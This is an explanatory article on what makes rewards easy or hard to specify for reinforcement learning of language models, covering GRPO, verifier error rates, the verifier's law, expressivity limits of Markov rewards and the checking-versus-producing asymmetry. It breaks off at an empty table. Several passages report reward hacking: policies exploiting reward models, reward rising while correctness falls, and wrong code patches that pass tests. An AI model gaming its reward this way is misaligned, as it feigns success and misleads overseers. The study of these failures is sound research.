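# Which properties of a task make its reward easy or hard to specify for reinforcement learning

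## What does it take to specify a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the field developed using games and simulators, which had scores built in. A language model that answers questions or edits software has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply one, using an answer key, a set of tests, a panel of judges, or a second model that imitates the judges. A line of code is enough to score some tasks, while for others even experts disagree about what deserves a high score.

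The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible output. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task sampled from the policy, including the working and the final answer. The *reward* is the number that the attempt receives, which training tries to increase. A *verifier* is any program, model or person that decides whether, or how far, an attempt succeeded. The *intended reward* is the score that a perfect measurement of the designer's goal would produce. The *proxy reward* is the score that the training run actually computes, and it is the only one used to train the policy.

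Imitation, the usual alternative to reinforcement learning, needs no reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to give higher probability to the words an expert wrote. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) points out that even a perfect imitator can only match its demonstrator. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen a strategy that appears in no demonstration. But this means the reward has to score outputs nobody has seen before.

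### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), shows what a reward does inside training. For one task, an update runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current policy, say 16.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the rollout's *advantage*: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
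4. Raise the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lower it for those with a negative one.

Verma gives a small example in which four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of the four were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Each correct attempt therefore has more influence on the policy update when correct attempts are rare. A cap on how far one step may shift a token's probability, and usually a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep a single batch from ruining the policy.

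Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compare each reward with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO compares it with the rewards for other attempts at the same question, which takes less compute and roughly cancels out the question's difficulty. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites an analysis in which this comparison understates the advantage on hard questions and overstates it on easy ones. If every attempt in a group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. One variant, DAPO, discards such groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the spread of the group's scores.

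### Learned scores and automatic checks

There are two common ways to produce the numbers in step 2. One, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns them from people's choices. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out the idea for agents whose environment supplies no reward. A person picks the better of two stretches of the agent's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the idea to InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. People compared two responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual training loss treats the difference between two responses' numbers as the log-odds that a person prefers the first. The policy then trains against the reward model's output. RLHF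 is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes a response good.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with an automatic check. A response received a reward of 10 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems and from instructions with constraints that a program can test. Adding a reward model's scores to the check's reward made the results noisier, and the check alone did better on school-level mathematics.

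The same developer may use both rule-based rewards and learned reward models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, comparing final answers with a key and running code against test cases. The model's first-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It did train reward models for general conversation in the later R1 model, one of them on 66,000 pairs of responses, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

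*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the hard part of RLHF as estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences. The score in RLVR is cleaner, but successes may be rare, so the main difficulty is finding any.

Even a cleaner reward can contain errors. A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a right attempt that it rejects, such as when a string-comparison program marks "0.5" wrong because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability of a reward of 1 when the intended reward is 0, and the false-negative rate as the probability of a reward of 0 when the intended reward is 1. Both rates therefore depend on what the designer wanted. A lucky guess is a false positive if the goal is sound reasoning, but not if the goal is only a correct final answer. A false positive that the policy can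 learn to trigger is an *exploitable error*. Training that reinforces it is one cause of *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward rises while the intended reward stays flat or falls.

### Four demands on a reward

Call a task's reward specifiable if someone can write a score that meets four demands:

1. It ranks outcomes as the designer intends.
2. A training run can compute it as often as it needs to.
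3. It still tracks the goal once a model optimises against it.
4. It gives the learner a signal, meaning that scores differ among the attempts the policy actually makes.

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by how well they rank outputs. They take pairs of outputs whose correct order they know and measure accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Ranking outputs correctly is the most basic requirement for a reward, and it assumes that a correct order exists.

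Reinforcement learning can require millions of scores, so each one must be quick to compute. R1-Zero's training scored 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A physician who needed five minutes for each would take more than 200 working years. Automated scoring can also be too slow. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took so long. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the GPU sat nearly idle while a CPU checked each proof step. For repairs to real codebases, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that running the tests gives the most faithful reward, but that the resources required push developers towards less demanding substitutes, such as textual similarity to a known fix.

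A score that ranks a fixed set of outputs very well can still fail in training, because training moves the policy towards outputs outside that set. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the observations available during RLVR are generally insufficient to detect the errors a verifier is accepting, so a rising reward curve does not establish that correctness is improving. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

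A reward must also provide a learning signal, and a perfectly accurate score can provide almost none. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves this for reward models using reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum time tenfold. The bound does not depend on accuracy, so a reward model that orders every pair correctly but with tiny gaps can teach more slowly than a less accurate one with wide gaps. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same effect. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works for one model may give nearly equal scores to all the likely outputs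 of another. In an extreme case, Verma's first run, the model could not yet do the task at all, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

### The verifier's law

The best-known statement about which tasks meet such demands comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the observation that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. The "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

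1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict on any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with the solution's quality.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei's example of a task with all five is a puzzle for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guess-and-check. The puzzle is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can test whether a packing is valid, and the size of the outer hexagon is the score.

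Objective truth helps a reward rank attempts as intended, because without agreement on which attempts are better there is no single ranking to reproduce. Fast checking and scalable checking both help in computing the reward at training scale, but a task can have one without the other. A test suite that runs for ten minutes is slow, yet a thousand machines can run a thousand copies of it at once. Continuous reward helps provide a learning signal, since graded scores distinguish attempts that a pass/fail check would score the same.

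Low noise clearly helps a reward rank attempts, but it is not enough on its own to make the score survive optimisation, because a correlation between score and quality always describes a particular set of attempts. A checker may agree with quality on nearly everything the policy writes today and still have a loophole that the policy finds a thousand updates later. None of the five properties directly covers that case. The list also doesn't require that a learner can restart the task and try again, a condition that Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel have since discussed.

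As evidence for the law, Wei observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few of the hard-to-check tasks that could have counted against the law. Most benchmarks also lack the fifth property. Wei's answer is that averaging pass/fail results over many problems yields a continuous score. This gives a continuous score for a model, but it doesn't distinguish between two failed attempts at the same problem.

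Practitioners repeat the idea as a rule of thumb. Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?* that the more verifiable a task is, the more we can improve it, and puts writing at the unverifiable end. It is safer to treat the law as a hypothesis, because "proportional" has no precise meaning until someone measures verifiability separately from progress, and a defender can always say that a task which resists progress isn't "solvable". A fair test would compare tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easy they are to check.

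### Three tasks

Three tasks illustrate these properties. The first is a competition mathematics problem with an integer answer, as in the AIME. The policy writes out its working and puts its final answer in a set place, and a program compares that number with the correct answer.

Another task is changing the code in a repository. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected tasks of this kind from 12 open-source Python projects. The policy receives a bug report or feature request and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. The human fix averages about 33 lines, though a different fix can be just as good. An average of about 121 tests determine whether the policy succeeds. Some fail before the fix and must pass after it, and the others check that nothing else has broken. The official procedure gives no partial credit, so a partial repair, a repair that breaks something else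 and a missing patch all count as failures (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

The last is written medical advice, such as a reply to someone who describes symptoms and asks what to do. According to *ConRub-Med* (2026), feedback on such answers has to go beyond checking for an exact match and capture factuality, completeness, safety and a suitable degree of uncertainty. A common approach is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion separately, and the sum is the reward. Writing new criteria for every question is expensive, so Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, looked for general criteria that could be reused across cases.

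| Property | Integer-answer mathematics | Repository code change | Written medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: one number is right | Largely: the code works or it does not, but "works" can mean more than the tests cover | In part: many facts are settled, the balance between completeness and caution is not |
| Fast checking | Yes, almost instant | Varies: the code has to be installed and run | Slow with a physician, fast with a model as judge |
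| Scalable checking | Yes | Yes, at the cost of many machines | Only with a model as judge |
| Low noise | High agreement with the key, but blind to faulty working | Moderate: tests miss some wrong patches | Weakest: depends on both the criteria and the judge |
| Continuous reward | No | No under the all-tests rule | Yes, as a sum over criteria |

Error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey show how large the errors in the noise row can be. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Integer answers avoid many of the notation problems that cause such rejections. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, an attacker with repeated tries found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. No comparable single figure exists for medical advice, but *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies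 a characteristic false positive, "vacuous credit", in which judges give a response high marks on a criterion even though it omits the information the criterion requires.

The table gives no clear ranking of tasks from easy to hard. Mathematics does best on the first four properties but has the coarsest score, because answers are marked only right or wrong. Medical advice does worst on noise and agreement, but its rubric can distinguish between two mediocre answers that a pass/fail check would score the same.

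## Can every task be written as a reward?

The comparison of mathematics, code and medical advice was based on the assumption that each goal can be turned into a number for training to increase. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that this is always possible. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether a reward can express a goal is a separate question from whether the reward can be measured, so even a designer who could observe everything might have a goal that no reward captures.

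The formal results use a standard model of a task. At each step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to another state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so a reward arriving t steps later counts for γᵗ of its value. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward.

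### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning full sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
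2. Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

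The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee that every history has a utility, u, whose expected value reproduces the designer's preferences. The fifth axiom is needed only if the reward must be Markov. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four are enough, because the reward at each step can be the change in u that the step causes.

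The axioms determine utilities only up to scale and an added constant, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each leaves the goal unchanged. GRPO discards the same information when it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether a designer accepts the axioms, and people have disputed some of them for decades. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that completeness excludes goals built on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. They also point to the Allais paradox, a pattern in which people prefer a sure prize to a gamble but reverse that choice once both options carry the same added chance of winning nothing. That reversal violates independence. For medical advice, completeness means that one designer must be willing to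 rank a thorough reply that alarms the patient against a short one that reassures, or to call them equally good. (Disagreement between several judges is a separate problem.)

### A task with no Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each type, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

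Their main example needs only two states and two actions. The agent makes one choice in the first state and one in the second, and the task is to choose different actions. So "a1 then a2" and "a2 then a1" are acceptable, while "a1 then a1" and "a2 then a2" are not. Write r₁ for rewards in the first state and r₂ for rewards in the second:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a1 then a2 | Yes | r₁(a1) + γr₂(a2) |
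| a2 then a1 | Yes | r₁(a2) + γr₂(a1) |
| a1 then a1 | No | r₁(a1) + γr₂(a1) |
| a2 then a2 | No | r₁(a2) + γr₂(a2) |

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, since each pair includes all four rewards once. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with return v. The unacceptable pair must then also total 2v, and neither can exceed v, so both equal v and all four policies are optimal. Both actions are therefore optimal in each state, and a Markov reward cannot make the best second action depend on the first. Letting the acceptable policies have different returns doesn't help, because two returns cannot both be higher than two others with the same total.

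Abel and colleagues give another example in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. This example is less troubling because, as Bowling and colleagues observe, the two policies produce identical histories, so a designer who cares about what happens has no reason to prefer either. The two-state task, by contrast, expresses a real preference about what happens. It violates the fifth axiom because whether a1 or a2 is preferred in the second state depends on the first step.

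A designer can find out whether a particular task is expressible. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure of Abel and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
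3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and beat the others by the widest possible margin.
4. If the margin is above zero, return those rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward exists.

The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the reward can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the design problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. The procedure also needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. Someone who has that list has largely solved the task already, so the procedure is more useful for testing what rewards can express than for writing them.

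Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside hand-made examples, although random sets of policies are a poor guide to how often people want such tasks.

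### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

If a task specifies only one desired policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this test is too weak. Training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. They therefore require a reward to order all policies correctly, and find that no Markov reward does this for most tasks in three broad classes.

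In multi-objective tasks, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express the combination only if it is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. This excludes the rule of maximising whichever objective is doing worst. Suppose one policy averages 1 on accuracy and 0 on kindness, and a second does the reverse. A policy that flips a fair coin between them averages 0.5 on both, so the rule ranks it above either. Under any single reward, its expected return is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a designer can still reduce several drives to one number, and even let their weights vary with the state. Minimum standards are much harder to reduce in this way.

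In a risk-sensitive task, the designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second has a higher average, 5.5. Economists model this caution by transforming the payoff with a curve that flattens as it rises. With a square root, the safe option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the returns of all possible trajectories, because a Markov reward can only rescale or shift them.

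Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is an instruction always to be *able* to return to the start state. A designer who knows the environment could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But those states differ between environments, and no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in all of them. A similar instruction for a coding agent would be never to leave a repository in a condition from which nobody can restore it.

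### Widening what the reward depends on

Many of these failures go away if the state includes a record of the past. In the two-state task, storing the first action is enough. The reward in the second state can then depend on that action, and a reward of 1 for a2 after a1, or for a1 after a2, expresses the task exactly. Bowling and colleagues note that adding to the state can also handle some risk-sensitive goals, where the right choice depends on how much reward the agent has already received.

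A *reward machine* organises this memory using a finite set of internal conditions, rules for moving between them, and a reward attached to each move. Suppose a coding agent must run the tests after its last edit. The machine needs two conditions, "tested" and "edited since the last test". An edit moves it to "edited since the last test", a test run moves it back to "tested", and submitting the code earns a reward only from "tested". The designer has to track only one fact about the past, which is whether the tests have been run since the last edit.

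At the extreme, the reward can depend on the complete history. Such a reward can express any goal that meets the first four axioms, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an agent may never see the same one twice. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, including reward machines and functions of whole trajectories, and concludes that none is both expressive enough to dominate the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Specialised algorithms exist for particular cases, including some of the multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks that Skalse and Abate discuss.

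### Language models and the linearity limit

The Markov limit largely does not apply to language models. Part-way through a response, a model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so it contains the history. RLVR also usually gives one reward for the finished response. A program that reads the whole response can easily check whether two choices in it differ. It can also take the lowest of several criterion scores, or the square root of a total. Skalse and Abate allow for this in their theorem on risk, which states that a reward can apply any curve to the return if the possible trajectories form a tree. Text generation meets this condition because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

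Another limit remains. For a prompt x, training maximises the expected reward

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and r(x, y) is the reward for it. J is linear in the probabilities. Each response contributes its own score in proportion to its own probability, whatever the other probabilities are. A goal about the distribution as a whole, such as variety across samples or a cap on rare disasters, generally has no such form.

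The first case is variety. Suppose a bug has two equally good fixes, each with a reward of 1, and the policy writes the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Expected reward is 1 for every p, but the chance that two samples differ is 2p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always writes the same fix. No choice of rewards for the two fixes can make p = 0.5 the unique best policy, because expected reward is linear in p. This is the "choose different actions" task with two samples in place of two states.

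A cap on disasters cannot be written as a reward, for the same reason as the worst-objective rule. Suppose a developer of medical advice allows at most one dangerous reply in 1,000 and, within that cap, wants as many helpful replies as possible. Policy A is helpful 60% of the time and never dangerous. Policy B is helpful 80% of the time and dangerous twice in 1,000. A policy that flips a fair coin between them is helpful 70% of the time and dangerous once in 1,000, so the developer ranks it first, A second and B last. If a helpful reply gets a reward of 1 and a dangerous reply a penalty of 50, B scores 0.7 and beats A's 0.6, although B breaks the cap. With a penalty of 200, A wins and the coin-flipping policy scores only 0.5. At exactly 100, all three tie. A penalty trades helpfulness against danger at a fixed rate instead of limiting danger. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally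 that even a reward on whole trajectories cannot express the goal of reaching some probability with no extra credit for exceeding it.

The two bug fixes have the same reward, but training to maximise expected reward may still favour one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and A is its advantage, here its reward minus the average. If two fixes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2, both fixes have an advantage of 0.2, but pA is larger for the more likely fix, so its lead grows. Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, so a fix that appears in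 12 of 16 rollouts receives a third as much reward per rollout as one that appears in 4. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable when expected reward is maximised, and regard the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as merely opposing it. However, that penalty changes the objective, because it is not linear in the probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the resulting optimum, in which each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they started with, so the variety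 comes from the starting model and the penalty, not the reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. To reduce that loss of accuracy, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses, which leaves the policy free to abandon wrong ones.

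Another way to reward variety is to score several responses together, so that the reward can depend on how they differ. This is far less practical for limiting rare disasters. If dangerous replies are capped at one in 1,000, a group of 16 will almost always contain none, whether the policy stays within the cap or exceeds it several times over.

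## When is an answer cheaper to check than to produce?

Even if a reward can express a goal, computing it often enough for training may take too many resources. Whether it does depends largely on how much work it takes to check an attempt compared with producing one. Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* include tasks that are easier to check than to do, tasks that are about equally hard, and tasks that are harder to check.

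A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to produce. Solving the puzzle can take many false starts, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are still in place. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, because a single wrong digit makes the sum wrong and the checker has to work through every column. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people.

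Wei's Sudoku and diet examples make different comparisons. The Sudoku example compares the effort of checking a grid with that of finding a correct one. The diet example compares the effort of testing a diet with that of merely proposing one, although finding a diet that works would also take years. For reinforcement learning, the second comparison is often the relevant one, because a policy can propose thousands of candidates with little compute and each of them needs a score.

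A reward can also be easy to compute when checking an answer is inherently no easier than producing it, if the verifier has a tool that the policy lacks. For example, a computer adds 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so a language model learning long addition can have a perfect reward with very little computation.

### Paying for the check in advance

Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a competition mathematics problem. *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without a key, checking a final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the number alone gives the checker so little evidence of whether it is correct. The essay calls the key *privileged information* because the verifier has it during training, but the model won't have it when someone asks a new question.

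Somebody has to solve each problem to write the answer key, but the same key can be used to check many attempts. Suppose a mathematician spends an hour on a problem, and training samples 16 attempts at it on each of ten passes through the data. That makes 160 attempts, or about 22 seconds of the mathematician's time per attempt.

Test suites do the same job for code. Reading patches is tedious, but good tests can check any number of them quickly. SWE-bench reused tests that the projects' own developers had already written. Where no tests exist, somebody has to decide what the code should do in situations the bug report doesn't cover. The most demanding version of this work is writing a formal specification, a mathematical statement of everything the software should do, which makes it possible to prove a program correct. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, writing the specification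 for a messy real-world application is often much harder and longer than writing the application.

Preparing in advance sometimes removes only part of the work of checking answers. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but a name that isn't on the list still needs research. Rubrics for medical advice are similar, since a physician can write the criteria once but a judge still has to do the work of applying them to every reply.

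A verifier can also use aids that a model generates from the task and the attempt, such as a critique or a set of tests inferred from the request. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that these aids add no information about correctness beyond what is in the task and the attempt. They can still save a lot of computation for a verifier with limited time.

### Certificates and counterexamples

Complexity theory makes this asymmetry precise. The class P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short *certificate* that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) illustrates the idea with the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second,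 but finding the pair is practically impossible. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with easily checked certificates have no efficient solution, but nobody has proved it. Both classes describe how running time grows with input size in the worst case, so they don't determine how long any one puzzle takes to solve or check.

Certificates also explain why tests are better at rejecting code than at approving it. A bug has a short certificate, which is an input on which the code fails. There is usually no certificate that the code works on every input, unless someone has a formal proof. A patch that fails a valid test is therefore wrong, but one that passes all 121 may still be wrong. Similarly, one dangerous sentence is enough to show that a reply giving medical advice is bad, but nothing that short can show that the reply omits nothing important.

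*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) classifies tasks by how far the prompt determines the correct output. Any remaining uncertainty that more information would remove is *resolvable*, and the rest is *subjective*.

- **Fully verifiable** tasks have neither kind of uncertainty. Examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification.
- **Ideally verifiable** tasks have only resolvable uncertainty. Examples are code with an ambiguous specification, where clarification helps, and medical diagnosis, where more tests help.
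- **Unverifiable** tasks have some subjective uncertainty. Examples are creative writing and open-ended advice.

A competition problem is fully verifiable, but a code change is often only ideally verifiable because bug reports omit details. In written medical advice, the diagnosis is ideally verifiable, but how bluntly to deliver it depends on the reader.

Majumdar likens the three categories to P, NP and problems without efficient verifiers, with the missing information in the middle category acting as the certificate, but warns that this is not a formal equivalence. The taxonomy concerns whether a right answer exists and provides little information about how hard that answer is to find or check. For example, whether a given program eventually halts has a definite answer, but no algorithm can find it for every program.

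Majumdar also proves that if a task has any subjective uncertainty, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on it. Suppose 70% of patients would judge a blunt reply acceptable and the rest would not. A verifier given only the question and the reply must return a single verdict, which will be wrong for one of the two groups. The error arises because acceptability depends on information the verifier doesn't have, in this case which patient is judging. A task can have many acceptable answers without this problem, since a verifier can accept them all. The proposition rules out only perfect accuracy. A verifier that returns the majority's verdict is still right 70% of the time, and a designer can remove the problem by stipulating whose judgement counts.

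### Is checking easier in general?

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that the common intuition drawn from P and NP holds only among those problems. Wentworth's counterexample is halting. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but impossible to verify in general that a given program does. A commenter gives a more ordinary example. Multiplying two primes immediately gives a semiprime (a product of exactly two primes), but recognising a large semiprime requires factoring it.

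The producer in these cases knows that the output is correct, unlike the person who proposes a diet. Checking can be much harder than producing only when a task has many correct answers and the producer chooses one. If there is a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can check someone else's by producing it again and comparing the two, so checking takes at most slightly more work than solving. Even with many correct answers, the producer can often remove the difficulty by supplying evidence, such as the two primes. One commenter therefore objects that "verify" should mean checking a proof that comes with the solution.

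Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from everyday experience, such as reviewing a paper rather than writing one. He also thought that the halting example compares making a clear case with judging a borderline one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, while judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough takes very precise instruments. But the person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one, just as someone who asked for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

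Wentworth answered that this strategy looks much less promising when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because an adversary searches for cases that fool the checker without looking doubtful. Christiano said such difficulties arise because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Christiano argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI systems could help by finding flaws. Wentworth doubted that people would notice the exceptions even if they were common. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest for "underhanded" C code, which looks innocent but misbehaves, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had explained them. Another commenter observed that confirming individual flaws is much easier than confirming that none remain.

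Both arguments apply to reinforcement learning. Sending back doubtful cases means giving a reward of 0 to any attempt that the verifier cannot confirm. This rejects some correct answers, but it pushes the policy towards answers that are easy to confirm. However, wrong answers that the verifier confidently accepts are still rewarded. A policy can act as Wentworth's implicit adversary without any intention to deceive, because every update favours whatever scored well.

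In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that Christiano's underlying view is stronger than "verification is easier than generation", and closer to the view that verification is generally easy. The difference matters for training because an answer can be much easier to check than to produce and still take too long to check. A referee might spend a day on a paper that took a year to write, but a day per score is far too slow for a training run.

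### Measuring the gap in language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the comparison into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average true score of the answers from a model f. A verifier g scores each answer, and a weight w based on that score raises or lowers the answer's probability. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by w(g)) − J(f).

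The simplest weighting keeps answers that the verifier scores above a threshold and discards the rest. If 4 of 10 answers are correct, and the verifier keeps 5 of which 3 are correct, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A relative version divides each question's gap by the room for improvement, which here is the 60 points between 40% and 100%, so the relative gap is one third.

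Models mostly checked their own work, sampling 128 answers per question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every checking method. Under some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. The results for trivia and Sudoku were more surprising, and are shown here for the Qwen-2 family of models. Gaps are in percentage points, and the trivia column gives the larger of two filters' results.

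| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
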